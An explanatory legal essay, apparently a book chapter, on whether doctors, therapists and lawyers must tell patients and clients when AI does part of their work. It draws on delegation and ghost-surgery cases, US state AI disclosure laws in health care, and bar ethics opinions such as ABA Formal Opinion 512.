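The man with prostate cancer has a weak claim if the software was only one of his doctor's sources. He might have a stronger one if a court decided that the software had done part of the doctor's job. Professionals often give parts of their work to other people, and detailed rules cover when they may do so and when they must disclose it. *Delegation* means giving someone else part of a professional task while remaining responsible for it. *Substitution* means having someone other than the agreed professional do all or a significant part of the work. Professionals can often delegate without telling anyone, but substitution usually requires the patient's or client's agreement.

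### What the rules on delegation require

Under most delegation rules, a professional may hand over only certain tasks, must choose a competent assistant and supervise the work, and stays responsible for the result. In medicine, for example, Pennsylvania's Act 61 of 2021 lets a physician delegate the task of obtaining a patient's informed consent for surgery, chemotherapy, blood transfusions and a few other procedures, according to the Pennsylvania House Committee on Appropriations' *Fiscal Note* on the bill. The delegate must be a physician assistant, nurse practitioner, registered nurse, midwife or resident (a doctor in specialist training), must know the patient's condition and the procedure, and must work under the physician's supervision or in collaboration with the physician. Patients can insist on hearing the information from the physician.

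A chatbot could not do this task in Pennsylvania, however well it explained the operation, because the list includes only people with clinical training. The list does not settle whether a nurse may read out an explanation that a chatbot wrote.

Lawyers may delegate work to people who hold no licence. Model Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association (ABA), which states adopt with their own changes, covers paralegals and other nonlawyers. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires partners to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep nonlawyers' conduct compatible with a lawyer's professional obligations. A lawyer who directly supervises a nonlawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the person's conduct meets the same standard. Under the ABA's *Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022), a lawyer is responsible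 for a nonlawyer's misconduct if the lawyer orders it or knowingly ratifies it. A partner or supervisor is also responsible if they learn of it in time to limit the harm and do nothing.

Suppose the chatbot's summary in the settlement letter cites a case that does not exist. If a paralegal had invented the case, the lawyer who sent the letter without checking could say she had not knowingly ratified the invention, but she would still be at fault for poor supervision. The same reasoning works for a chatbot, and the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 applies the supervision rules to generative AI. Under the North Dakota Courts' comment on the supervision rule, lawyers should also take into account that nonlawyers lack legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. Both points apply at least as strongly to software.

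But Rule 5.3 does not require the lawyer to tell the client about the paralegal. If AI is just another nonlawyer assistant, the client is entitled only to careful checking. Any duty of disclosure based on the analogy has to come from the cases where delegation went too far.

### Another surgeon, a non-doctor and a physician assistant

In 1977 Thomas Perna agreed to an operation to remove kidney stones. His consent form named Dr Pirozzi, a urologist who had treated him before, along with unnamed "assistants". Pirozzi was not on duty that day, and two other members of his practice operated. The group usually decided just before an operation who would do it, and nothing indicated that Perna knew this. He found out who had operated when he returned to hospital with complications.

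In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a surgeon commits battery by operating on a patient who has not agreed to that surgeon, even if the surgeon is skilful and the patient benefits. The claim against Pirozzi, who had agreed to operate but did not, was instead for breaking that agreement and his duty to the patient. The court ordered a new trial, partly because of unrelated errors in the first one, and said a jury could award damages for the distress of learning too late who had operated.

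Perna did not claim that anyone had hidden a risk from him or that he would have refused the operation if he had known more. A patient whose doctor did not disclose an AI recommendation would struggle most to prove those two things, which helps explain why the analogy attracts supporters of disclosure. The judges said that a patient may agree to an operation by any member of a group, or by a resident working under supervision, but "has the right to know who will operate".

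In 2010 Dana Hurley's gynaecologist, Dr Mary Kirk, performed her laparoscopic hysterectomy with more help than Hurley knew about. Art Bowen, a licensed practical nurse and certified surgical assistant but not a doctor, had assisted Kirk in 40 to 50 earlier cases. Kirk cut and cauterised the tissue on the left side of the uterus, and Bowen did the same on the right under her direction. During the operation someone perforated Hurley's ureter, and she later needed further surgery. Kirk had left blank the section of the consent form for naming anyone who would perform "significant surgical task(s)".

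In *Dana Hurley v. Mary Kirk and Art Bowen* (2017), the Supreme Court of Oklahoma held that Kirk, a surgeon, had a duty to tell Hurley, her patient, about Bowen, who was not a doctor, and his part in the surgery. Kirk and Bowen described Bowen as an extension of the surgeon's hands, while Hurley said that he had performed half the operation. The judges wrote that no physician has "carte blanche" to delegate tasks to a non-doctor. A jury would still have to decide whether the undisclosed extra risk had caused Hurley's injury.

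*Hurley* is closer than *Perna* to most uses of AI, because the professional the patient had agreed to was present and in charge throughout. A doctor might also offer Kirk's defence for using software. The judges were unpersuaded because of how much Bowen did, and supervision did not excuse the failure to tell the patient.

The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided *Shinal v. Toms*, a case about the conversation before surgery, on 20 June 2017, the same day as *Hurley*. Megan Shinal had a recurring non-malignant brain tumour. *Delegation of Physician Responsibility in Obtaining Informed Consent* (2018) recounts that she had a 20-minute consultation with her neurosurgeon, Dr Steven Toms, and later asked questions of his physician assistant, who also gave her information about the surgery. Shinal signed a consent form. During the operation Toms perforated her carotid artery, leaving her with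 brain damage and partial blindness. She testified that she would have chosen a less aggressive operation if she had known about the alternatives. The trial judge told the jurors they could consider what any qualified assistant had told her, and they found for Toms.

Pennsylvania's highest court ordered a new trial. The majority held that the duty to obtain consent "belongs solely to the physician" and requires a face-to-face exchange, in a passage quoted in *Seismic Shift in Pennsylvania Medical Malpractice Informed Consent Cases* (Kramer and Tran, 2017). The vote was 4–3 (Robeznieks, *Informed-consent ruling may have "far-reaching, negative impact"*). Justice Max Baer, dissenting, would have let doctors delegate the conversation while staying liable for it. The legislature in effect sided with Baer four years later, when Act 61 undid the ruling (Stevens & Lee, *Back to 2017*).

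Act 61 kept the patient's right to insist on the physician, but patients can use that right only if they know they are dealing with someone else. Shinal could see that she was talking to a physician assistant, but a patient reading a message from the surgeon cannot see that software drafted it. Patients usually notice a human assistant who meets them, so much ordinary delegation needs no formal notice. AI nearly always works out of sight, like Bowen, who assisted while Hurley was under anaesthetic.

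Later New Jersey cases limit how far patients can rely on *Perna*. Lundmark (1996), in *Surgery by an Unauthorized Surgeon as a Battery*, defines "ghost surgery" as an operation by a surgeon the patient never agreed to. The state's Supreme Court quoted that definition in *Howard* (2002), where a surgeon had allegedly misrepresented his experience. The court wrote that *Perna* did not help the patient because the surgeon he had agreed to did perform the operation. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *Walter Starozytnyk et al. v. Dr. Steven M. Reich*, a patient had agreed to a spinal fusion, mistakenly believing that a particular vascular surgeon would assist. He could not show any injury from the change, and the trial judge rejected his claims for battery, breach of contract and breach of duty.

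The prostate patient's surgeon will probably do the operation himself, so the case looks more like *Howard* than *Perna*. If software replaces anyone here, it replaces the person who gave the advice.

### Temporary lawyers

Law firms hire temporary lawyers for busy periods, and clients never meet them. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether clients should know who is doing the work, even though the temporary lawyers are fully qualified.

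The ABA's ethics committee concluded in Formal Opinion 88-356 (1988) that a firm does not have to tell the client about a temporary lawyer if the firm's own lawyers supervise closely or, as Jenner & Block summarises the opinion, adopt the work as their own. The D.C. Bar notes that Kentucky's Supreme Court and the bar associations of Illinois, New York and Ohio rejected that conclusion.

The American Bar Association's committee became stricter in *ABA Formal Opinion 08-451* (2008), which deals with outsourcing, often to companies abroad. Under the opinion, the outsourcing lawyer remains ultimately responsible for competent service. But a client who hires a firm does not automatically authorise it to share confidential information with outside entities that the firm cannot effectively supervise and control. According to ABA Journal's *Do Tell*, the committee distinguished its earlier opinion,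 which had assumed a closer relationship between the firm and the temporary lawyer. The Oregon State Bar likewise contrasts the close supervision in the 1988 opinion with the "attenuated" relationships of outsourcing.

The Illinois State Bar Association's *Opinion 19-04* requires more. Lawyers who outsource work must ordinarily tell the client and obtain informed consent, and must always do so when they hand complete or substantial responsibility for a matter to an unaffiliated lawyer. This is a form of materiality test, because the duty is strictest when the outsider's role is large enough to matter to the client.

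The outsourcing opinion fits a chatbot better than the one on temporary lawyers does. The firm can read everything the chatbot produces, but it has little control over the company that runs the chatbot, and the client's information may leave the firm. The firm would probably reply that it adopts the output as its own, which was enough in 1988. But "adopting" work can mean checking every authority and standing behind the conclusion, or just signing the letter. A lawyer who recommends the settlement because the chatbot did, without reading the cases, has adopted the advice only in the second sense. The AI has then made the judgment, and the client has not received the lawyer's opinion they paid for.

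### How far the analogy holds

The argument from these cases is that professionals must tell people when someone else does a significant part of the agreed work, and that AI can do such a part. The argument is weakest where it treats AI as "someone". Cohen calls this "anthropomorphizing" the software but tries the analogy anyway, because he thinks he would use it if he had to argue for a breach of informed consent.

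AI's lack of a licence seems to strengthen the argument for disclosure. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979, only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, and AI may not diagnose or treat patients. Bowen at least had a nursing qualification and had to apply for hospital privileges, and a licensing board can discipline a nurse. If it was wrong to conceal Bowen's role, concealing the role of something with no qualifications seems worse.

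But the software's lack of a licence does not by itself establish a duty to disclose. The same California rules let a licensed physician use AI as a tool if the care meets the usual standard, and they contain no general duty to notify patients. If the software is a tool, it has not taken the doctor's place. If it is practising medicine, its use is unlawful, and telling the patient does not make it lawful, because a patient cannot confer a licence by agreeing to treatment. Disclosure is most useful between these two cases, when a licensed doctor formally makes the decision but the software has produced much of the analysis.

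Regulators can also vouch for a device in ways they cannot for an assistant. FDA review covers a stated use and may include a trial on hundreds of patients, whereas Bowen and the other parties were unclear about whether the hospital had ever approved the privileges he requested. A good record on a defined task is a reason to trust the software with that task. But clearance bears on competence, and Perna's surgeons were also qualified. He complained that he had not agreed to have them operate on him.

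A more serious difficulty is that *Perna* and *Hurley* both involved carrying out a treatment, not recommending one. Cohen thinks patients arguably expect the surgeon alone to operate more than they expect the doctor alone to come up with the recommendation. Patients generally know that doctors have help in forming opinions. The distinction is less secure in Oklahoma, where the courts apply informed consent to noninvasive care too. ECRI's *Informed Consent* (2016) describes the case behind that rule, in which a woman who had accidentally swallowed a nail sued over an emergency doctor's advice. But the doctor's duty in that case was to mention reasonable alternatives to the treatment, which is different from a duty to say who had thought of it.

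Cohen tests the distinction by applying *Perna* to diagnosis instead of surgery. In his example, a patient goes to see Dr House, a renowned diagnostician, but one of House's junior colleagues makes the diagnosis without the patient being told. Cohen thinks a claim for lack of informed consent could succeed, at least in a state that does not limit the doctrine to surgery. He also imagines a urologist who makes recommendations about breast cancer. The patient may seem wronged only because the care was probably bad, so Cohen stipulates that the urologist meets the professional standard. Even then, his sense that the patient has been wronged does not clearly go away.

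If House examines the patient, reaches his own view and compares it with the junior's, the patient has received what he came for. If House merely signs the diagnosis, the patient has received the junior's judgment under House's name. The American Medical Association's rule on substitute surgeons, which the judges quoted in *Perna*, draws a similar line for operations. When the surgeon merely assists a resident, the resident becomes the operating surgeon and the patient must know, even though the senior surgeon is in the room. Cohen reaches the same result for AI, finding the analogy stronger the more automatically the doctor follows the software.

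House's fame makes the example easier than most real cases. Few patients choose their radiologist, and a hospital patient may never learn who read their scan. Such patients cannot complain that they were promised one doctor and got another, but they can reasonably expect that some qualified person examined the scan, so long as a doctor signs the report. That expectation would support disclosure when the software's reading takes effect without independent review, but it would give little reason for disclosure when the radiologist read the scan properly and also consulted the software.

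The eye-screening system IDx-DR is difficult for a different reason. No clinician has to interpret the eye images it analyses. In 2018, the FDA permitted the system's sale for use in primary care offices to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina in people with diabetes. The system gives one of two results: refer the patient to an eye specialist, if it detects more than mild retinopathy, or screen again in 12 months. The FDA's review included a trial with 900 participants, in which the system performed well.

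Here the AI makes the whole judgment, but it is hard to say whom it replaced. The patient did not go to an eye specialist, and the family doctor would not normally have read the images. If the alternative was no screening that day, the patient has gained something. Cohen suggests a different analogy, to cases on doctors' qualifications, since a device like this lets an ordinary practice do a specialist's work. But most courts do not require doctors to disclose inexperience, so a patient who relied on that analogy would probably lose.

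The practical case for telling the patient is much stronger than the legal one. Both results concern only diabetic eye disease, not glaucoma or other eye diseases, but a patient with blurred vision who is told to return in a year may assume that an eye doctor has looked and found nothing. One sentence would prevent this: "A computer checks these pictures for diabetic eye disease, and no eye specialist will look at them." A patient who knows this can mention the blurred vision.

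### Whether human review makes disclosure unnecessary

Opinion 88-356 excuses a firm from telling the client when its own lawyers have supervised the work. A legislator could write the same exemption for AI, excusing disclosure whenever a professional has reviewed the output. This would reward checking and spare patients a notice about every draft, but it depends on reviewers noticing when the output is wrong.

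Mia Bonta, who introduced AB 1979, cites evidence against that assumption in the Medical Board of California's analysis. In a 2023 study, well-made AI slightly improved clinicians' diagnoses of certain disorders. But when clinicians received advice from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell to 62%, from 73% without AI. If they had reliably corrected the software, their accuracy would have stayed near 73%.

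The study does not establish how often clinical software is this biased, and a hospital with a good system might reasonably expect a small improvement. But patients have most to gain from disclosure when the advice is wrong, which is when the reviewers did worst. A rule that excuses disclosure because "a clinician reviewed the result" would therefore rely on a safeguard that failed when patients most needed the information.

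Reviewers also cannot see some errors. The recruiter who opens the top thirty résumés may find a weak applicant and reject them, but however carefully they read those thirty, they will not find a strong applicant whom the software ranked 200th. If an exemption for human review covered the whole vacancy, the employer would not have to disclose the software's role to the 370 people whose applications nobody had reviewed.

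An exemption could still work if it required independent review and not just a signature. A radiologist could record a reading before the software's marks appear on the screen, and the hospital's logs would show the order. House would then have examined the patient before hearing from the junior. This gives up some of the time the software was supposed to save, so many departments would prefer to tell patients. That seems acceptable, because a department could still rely on the software for speed if it disclosed that it was doing so.

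### Laws that forbid the handover

Some legislators have gone further than requiring disclosure and banned certain uses of AI. California's AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), bars hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or to direct unlicensed staff in such a function. The second ban covers software directing staff, the reverse of ordinary delegation. A clinic could not, for example, have a receptionist adjust patients' insulin doses on a program's instructions.

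When AI only informs care, the provider must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". An earlier version, described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) for its May meeting, was stricter. It barred clinical decisions based solely on a decision-support system's output and required providers to ensure that a professional *exercised* independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output.

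A radiologist might be free to overrule the software but never do so. The May version would have required her clinic to ensure that she actually used her judgment, but under the enacted version, leaving her able to disagree may be enough. The clinic's position would be weaker if it scheduled so many scans that she had no time to examine them, because it would then be hard to say she was able to disagree. The change in wording looks significant after the 2023 results, because the clinicians who accepted biased advice were presumably able to reject it.

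It is unclear how the act applies to a system like IDx-DR. The section has no exception for FDA-reviewed devices and does not list the functions that require a licence. A practice would have to determine whether ruling out serious retinopathy is such a function. If it is, the act prohibits the fully independent use that the FDA permitted.

The act also exempts documentation that "does not involve the application of professional judgment". An ambient scribe that only transcribes should qualify, but one that decides which symptoms to include in a summary may not, if the Royal College of Physicians is right about how much judgment summarising takes. Violations by doctors go to the state's medical boards, which can seek an injunction if the violation amounts to unlicensed practice. The new section does not require anyone to tell patients that AI was used, so they will have to trust that the professional's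 judgment was independent.

Illinois combines a ban on some uses of AI in therapy with a consent requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025 and covers therapists, including psychologists, social workers and counsellors. They may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, conduct therapeutic communication with clients or detect emotions or mental states. AI may generate treatment plans or recommendations only if the therapist reviews and approves them. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing, records and similar support, but remain fully responsible for it. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

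If a therapist uses AI for support work such as note-taking and the session is recorded or transcribed, the client must first be told in writing that AI will be used and why, and must then agree. Accepting broad terms of use does not count as agreement, and the client can withdraw consent later. These conditions avoid the "front-door consent" that makes many clinic forms meaningless.

The consent rule covers the recording, however, and not the AI's influence on the therapy. A therapist who wants software to transcribe a session needs the client's consent. If she types up her own notes, has the software draft a treatment plan from them and then approves the plan, the act appears not to require her to tell the client. Most clients would probably care more about AI shaping their treatment than about AI helping with the notes. The approval requirement is supposed to protect them, but it depends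 on the kind of review that failed in the 2023 study.

Nevada has also prohibited AI from providing mental health care that would count as professional practice if a person provided it, according to the American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025). The association notes that the Illinois act does not apply to physicians. A psychologist in Chicago therefore may not use software that claims to detect a client's emotions, but the act does not cover a psychiatrist who treats the same person.

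## Medical disclosure laws: what must be said, when and about which tools

The materiality test requires doctors to work out what a reasonable patient would want to know. Several American states have passed laws that remove most of this judgment. Clinics there must tell patients about AI whenever a specified kind of tool does a specified job, such as writing a message or transcribing a visit, even if knowing would not have changed any patient's decision. Regulators can enforce these laws without showing that a failure to disclose caused an injury.

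These laws cover only a small part of medicine. According to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), state legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of 2026. Of these, 33 became law, many of them about insurers or consumer chatbots. Where no disclosure law applies, doctors often have no specific duty to mention AI.

Suppose Rosa has a chest scan for a persistent cough. AI software marks a small nodule in her lung and rates it as low risk. The radiologist looks at the images, agrees and signs the report. A generative AI tool then uses the report to draft a message for the clinic's patient portal. The message says that the nodule is probably harmless and that Rosa should have another scan in a year. A nurse edits the message to soften one sentence, then sends it. Rosa doesn't know that AI was used for either the scan reading or the message.

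Whether anyone has to tell a patient that AI was used in her care depends on where she lives. The table compares five state laws, none of which gives patients a right to refuse AI.

| Law, and when it took effect | Trigger | Who must tell the patient | When | Form | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 (January 2025) | Generative AI produces a message about the patient's health | The hospital, clinic or doctor's office | In every such message | A disclaimer, plus instructions for reaching a person | A licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message |
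| Texas SB 1188 (September 2025) | A practitioner uses AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the record | The practitioner | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Texas HB 149 (January 2026) | AI plays a part in a health service or treatment | The provider of the service | By the date the provider first gives the service | Clear, conspicuous and in plain language; a web link is enough | In an emergency, notice can wait until it is reasonably possible |
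| Rhode Island's notification act (June 2026) | AI documents a visit | The provider or facility | Not specified | Not specified | None |
| Louisiana Act 649 (August 2026) | A professional records a visit for AI to transcribe | The professional | Before recording starts | Spoken | None |

### California and the message a nurse has read

AB 3030 applies only to messages about a patient's health that are produced by generative AI, meaning AI that creates text, speech or other content. It does not cover reminders about appointments or bills. AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030* requires the disclaimer at the top of a letter or email, on screen throughout an online chat or video, and at both the start and end of a phone call.

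The bill's supporters worried that patients would trust software as they trust their doctor. *AB 3030* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets. The committee hoped that patients who knew where their instructions came from would treat them with "an appropriate degree of skepticism".

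Rosa would get no disclaimer in California. Her nurse holds a licence and has read and reviewed the message, so the exemption applies. The act doesn't cover the scan software either, because it classified an image for the radiologist and did not generate a message to her. If a receptionist had sent the draft without a clinician reading it, the message would have needed a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a person. Rosa could have called to ask whether a year was soon enough, but she still would not have known about the software that rated the nodule.

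Under the amendments that the committee proposed in April 2024, messages that a clinician had reviewed would still have needed a disclaimer saying that AI had generated them and a human had reviewed them. By the end of June, legislators had exempted these messages altogether, according to the Medical Board of California.

The April wording seems the better rule, though there is a reasonable case for the exemption. The committee wanted patients to know when no provider had been directly involved in writing their instructions, and Rosa's nurse was involved. But the act does not define "reviewed", and the nurse can check only that the message matches the report, because she doesn't have the scan and probably isn't trained to read one. The April wording would have required the clinic to add one line, which would have given Rosa a reason to ask whether the doctor had chosen the one-year interval.

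### Texas and the scan

Texas law covers the part of Rosa's care that California's leaves out. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they stay within the scope of their licence, no other law forbids the use, and they review all records that the AI creates to the standards of the Texas Medical Board. They must also disclose the use to their patients. Review does not remove the duty to disclose, as it does in California, so even a radiologist who examined Rosa's images carefully before agreeing with the software would have to tell her that they used it.

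How Rosa would find out is less clear. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that the act does not specify how physicians should disclose AI use. The law firm Phelps Dunbar thinks they can do so orally or in writing, and advises providers to decide who will give the notice and where to document it. Rosa's radiologist will probably never meet her. The act requires disclosure to "the practitioner's patients", which could mean telling Rosa about this scan or telling everyone that the department uses such software.

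The portal message is harder to classify. If the drafting tool only reworded the radiologist's report, it did no diagnostic work and SB 1188 does not apply to it. If it worked out the one-year interval itself from Rosa's record, it probably recommended a course of treatment, and whoever used it must disclose that. The nurse who edited the message may not know which happened.

With a specific notice, Rosa could ask how closely the radiologist had looked, or get a second reading from a hospital that uses different software. She could also mention that she smoked for thirty years, in case the software used only the images.

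HB 149 applies more widely and requires earlier notice. Its codified text, Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), applies the duty when an AI system is used "in relation to health care service or treatment". That plainly includes the scan software and probably the drafting tool. Because the notice is due no later than the day of the scan, Rosa could ask about the software before anyone relies on it. If she had arrived unconscious after a car crash, the hospital could have scanned her first and told her, or her personal representative, as soon as reasonably possible.

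The act's section on health care, however, uses the notice required of government agencies, which must tell consumers that they are "interacting with an artificial intelligence system". Rosa never interacted with the scan software, which ran on her images after she had gone home. Read literally, the act would require the hospital to give her either a false notice or no notice.

Lawyers have generally read the law more sensibly. The law firm Akerman, in *New Year, New AI Rules*, takes it to require conspicuous written disclosure when AI is used in a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The American Medical Association also reads it as applying whenever AI is used in a service, whether or not the patient talks to the AI. This reading fits the phrase "in relation to" and is safer for a hospital. It doesn't settle how much detail the notice must contain, such as whether Rosa should be told that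 the software rates nodules or only that the hospital uses AI.

### Rhode Island, Louisiana and Utah

Rhode Island and Louisiana passed laws on ambient scribes in 2026. Rhode Island's rule, which Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island's new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) quotes in full, requires providers who use AI to document a visit to notify patients and, after the visit, to check what the AI wrote for accuracy. It sets no deadline for the notice, so a patient might learn about the scribe only after the recording ends.

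Louisiana's *Act No. 649* (Louisiana Legislature, 2026) requires the professional to notify the patient aloud before recording any part of an appointment that AI will transcribe. In *This Encounter is Being Recorded* (Tran, 2026), a lawyer for a malpractice insurer advises doctors that a sign or an intake form can add to the spoken notice but should not replace it.

The sponsor's original bill, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 475* (2026), would have required the patient's verbal consent. A patient who refused would still have had the appointment, without AI transcription. The House removed the consent requirement, as the Louisiana Legislature's *HB 475 Engrossed* (2026) shows. Tran writes that a provider may therefore legally record a visit after giving notice, even if the patient objects. AGG's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters*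 advises organisations to decide in advance whether they will turn the tool off on request.

A patient who wants to talk about his drinking can ask the doctor to stop the recording. If the doctor refuses, the patient has to choose between discussing it while being recorded, leaving it out and going elsewhere. These options are poor, but having them is better than finding out about the recording later.

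Neither state's scribe law would help Rosa with her scan or her message. If her doctor had used a scribe when she first came in about the cough, she would have heard about the scribe but not about the software that rated the nodule. This makes some sense, because a recording captures her private conversation and she can respond to the notice on the spot. The ability to respond is one of the two factors in the framework Mello and her colleagues proposed. But the scan software had far more influence on whether she waits a year.

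According to the American Medical Association's brief, a 2025 amendment, SB 226, limits Utah's disclosure duty to "high-risk" interactions with generative AI, meaning those that collect personal information, such as health information, and give personalised advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a decision. A physician or other licensed professional must prominently disclose the AI at the start of the interaction or when providing the service. The law currently runs until July 2027. Rosa's message would probably not count, because she is corresponding with a nurse. If she wrote back to ask whether she could fly with a nodule and a chatbot answered, the professional would have to disclose the AI.

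### Where patients can say no

Patients' legal right to refuse AI is mostly limited to therapy. Like the Illinois therapy act, the laws that Maine and Colorado passed in 2026 require the client's consent before AI records or transcribes a session. Maine's law is unusually specific about what the therapist must first explain in writing. According to Manatt Health, the explanation must cover what the tool is for, how it will store and retain the session data, whether the data will be used for training, and how it will be deleted when the services end. A client who accepts transcription but doesn't want her sessions used for training can therefore refuse consent.

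As in Illinois, the duty depends on the recording, so it may not cover a treatment plan that software drafts. Arizona's rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closes much of that gap. Behavioural health professionals there will have to obtain and document informed consent before providing any services that involve AI, according to *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026). On its face, this covers treatment plans as well as recordings. It also resembles ordinary medical consent more closely than any of the laws in the table.

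Patients can more easily be given a veto over AI in therapy than in radiology, because a therapist can go back to taking notes by hand, while a hospital would have to run a parallel system.

### One notice at registration, or one for every tool

A Texas hospital could try to comply by putting the sentence "We may use artificial intelligence in your care" in its registration pack. If the sentence is easy to find and the patient sees it before the first treatment, it arguably satisfies HB 149. It may also satisfy SB 1188, since the hospital's practitioners have in a sense disclosed their use of AI. The hospital could put the details on a web page, because HB 149 allows a link.

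Rosa might have signed that form two years before her cough, too early for it to mention that software would rate a nodule. By the time the portal message arrived, she would have had no reason to remember the form. It also gives her nothing to ask about, since "may use" is true of almost any hospital. Critics are right to call this disclosure in name only. Colorado's general law on automated decisions, revised in May 2026, accepts even weaker notice. Businesses can usually comply by posting it prominently on a public website, and the law largely exempts health providers that fall under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

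Hospitals reply that a separate notice for each tool would be worse. During one admission a patient might encounter an AI scribe, software that sorts scans by urgency, a sepsis alert and several AI-drafted messages. The patient would soon stop reading the notices and might miss the one that mattered. Tran compares them to "This call is being recorded for quality assurance", which people have heard so often that they no longer notice it. California's approach could have the same problem, because a patient with diabetes who gets an automated message every week would see the same disclaimer about fifty times a year.

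The reply is a good argument against a notice for every tool, but it does not justify the registration form, which takes some of the patient's attention without any benefit. A clinic could give one notice at the point where AI has affected the advice. Rosa's portal message could cover both the scan and the draft in two sentences, which she would read while deciding whether to wait a year: "Software rated this nodule as low risk, and a radiologist checked the scan and agreed. AI helped write this message, so please call us if anything is unclear or you would like a second reading."

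None of the five laws requires that notice. California's April draft came close to requiring it for the message, and a strict reading of SB 1188 comes close to requiring it for the scan. A clinic that wanted to send the notice anyway would have to make sure the radiology report recorded the software's role, because otherwise the nurse who edits the message would not know there was anything to disclose.

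## Lawyers, judges and arbitrators: what clients, courts and parties must be told

Doctors owe disclosure mainly to their patients, but lawyers have duties to both clients and courts. A client deciding whether to settle, for example, needs to know how far to trust the lawyer's advice. A court must be able to rely on what the lawyer files. Judges and arbitrators have a different duty to the parties, who are entitled to a decision by the person appointed to make it.

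The same work can satisfy one of these duties and breach another. If a chatbot drafts a brief and everything in it is true, the lawyer who files it has not misled the judge. But the client may still have a complaint, because they paid for that lawyer's skill and judgment.

### What Opinion 512 requires lawyers to tell clients

The American Bar Association's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI, in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, because each state sets and enforces its own rules for lawyers. It relies largely on Model Rule 1.4, which requires lawyers to explain a matter well enough for the client to make informed decisions. The committee concluded that lawyers do not always have to mention AI, but described several situations in which they must.

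When a client asks, a lawyer must say truthfully whether she used AI and how she did the work. As with patients, this duty helps only those who think to ask. A lawyer must also disclose her use of AI if the engagement agreement or a corporate client's guidelines for outside lawyers require it.

A lawyer must get a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a self-learning tool, meaning one that may use what people type to improve itself. Such a tool could repeat one client's confidences in an answer to a stranger. Without waiting to be asked, the lawyer must explain why she wants to use the tool, what information would go into it, how others might use that information against the client, and what the client would gain. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough, so the rule is much stricter than the practice of many hospitals, which rely on registration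 forms.

Lawyers must also consult the client when AI affects the basis or reasonableness of the fee. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time spent on the work, including checking the AI's output. A flat fee that was reasonable before may become unreasonable if the software does most of the work in minutes.

Lawyers must also consult the client when the tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case. The committee's examples are predicting how a lawsuit will turn out and choosing a jury. It reasoned that a client would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to the tool. This materiality test is much like the one in *Canterbury*, but it applies to advice and does not require the client to prove an injury.

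In the earlier settlement letter example, the lawyer probably doesn't need to mention the chatbot if it summarised the case law and she then read the cases and formed her own view. But if she also asked it for the client's chances at trial, and its answer of 30% helped persuade her to recommend the offer, her advice is AI-shaped. She then has to tell the client, even if she examined the estimate carefully. The duty is therefore wider than the committee's contrast between judgment and deference might suggest, because it covers a lawyer who exercised her own judgment.

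If she simply passed on the 30%, telling the client would not be enough, because under the same opinion lawyers may not leave legal advice or the negotiation of a claim to AI alone. A lawyer who admitted to deferring to the software would be admitting to a breach, so lawyers are unlikely to tell clients that they deferred. Clients can still learn a lot from a lawyer who explains how she used the output: "Software put your chances at trial at 30%. I have read the closest cases and think that is slightly low, but I would still accept the offer."

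### State bars that require more or less

Kentucky's bar association took a narrower view a few months before Opinion 512. Under its Ethics Opinion E-457, lawyers need not disclose routine use of AI for research unless they outsource the work, charge the client for the AI, or must disclose it under court rules. A Kentucky lawyer could probably leave the chatbot out of the settlement letter if they used it only for research. The opinion does not clearly cover the 30% estimate, the part the client would most want to hear about.

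North Carolina's State Bar drew on the rules for delegation in its 2024 Formal Ethics Opinion 1. A lawyer need not tell the client about ordinary uses such as research, but giving AI a substantive task is like outsourcing it to a nonlawyer and requires the client's informed consent in advance. This is stricter than Opinion 512, which usually requires only consultation about significant decisions.

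A task force of the New York State Bar Association went further still in 2024, advising lawyers to tell clients whenever they use AI tools in their cases. That advice is simple to follow, but it treats using a search engine that shows an AI summary the same as using AI to predict the verdict. The association's newer *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its House of Delegates approved on 31 October, separately define "material use" and "consequential use" and include a guideline on communication, disclosure and consent.

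The State Bar of California revised its *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, partly because the state's Supreme Court had asked it to address AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks without step-by-step instructions. Under the revised guidance, a lawyer "must consider disclosure" to the client, including how she will use the technology and its benefits and risks. Disclosure "may be appropriate" when AI materially affects decision-making. On their own, these phrases are weaker than Opinion 512, since a lawyer could consider disclosure and decide against it. But California lawyers must also ensure that clients understand who is giving the legal advice and how substantive decisions are being made. The lawyer with the 30% estimate would probably have to mention the software to do that.

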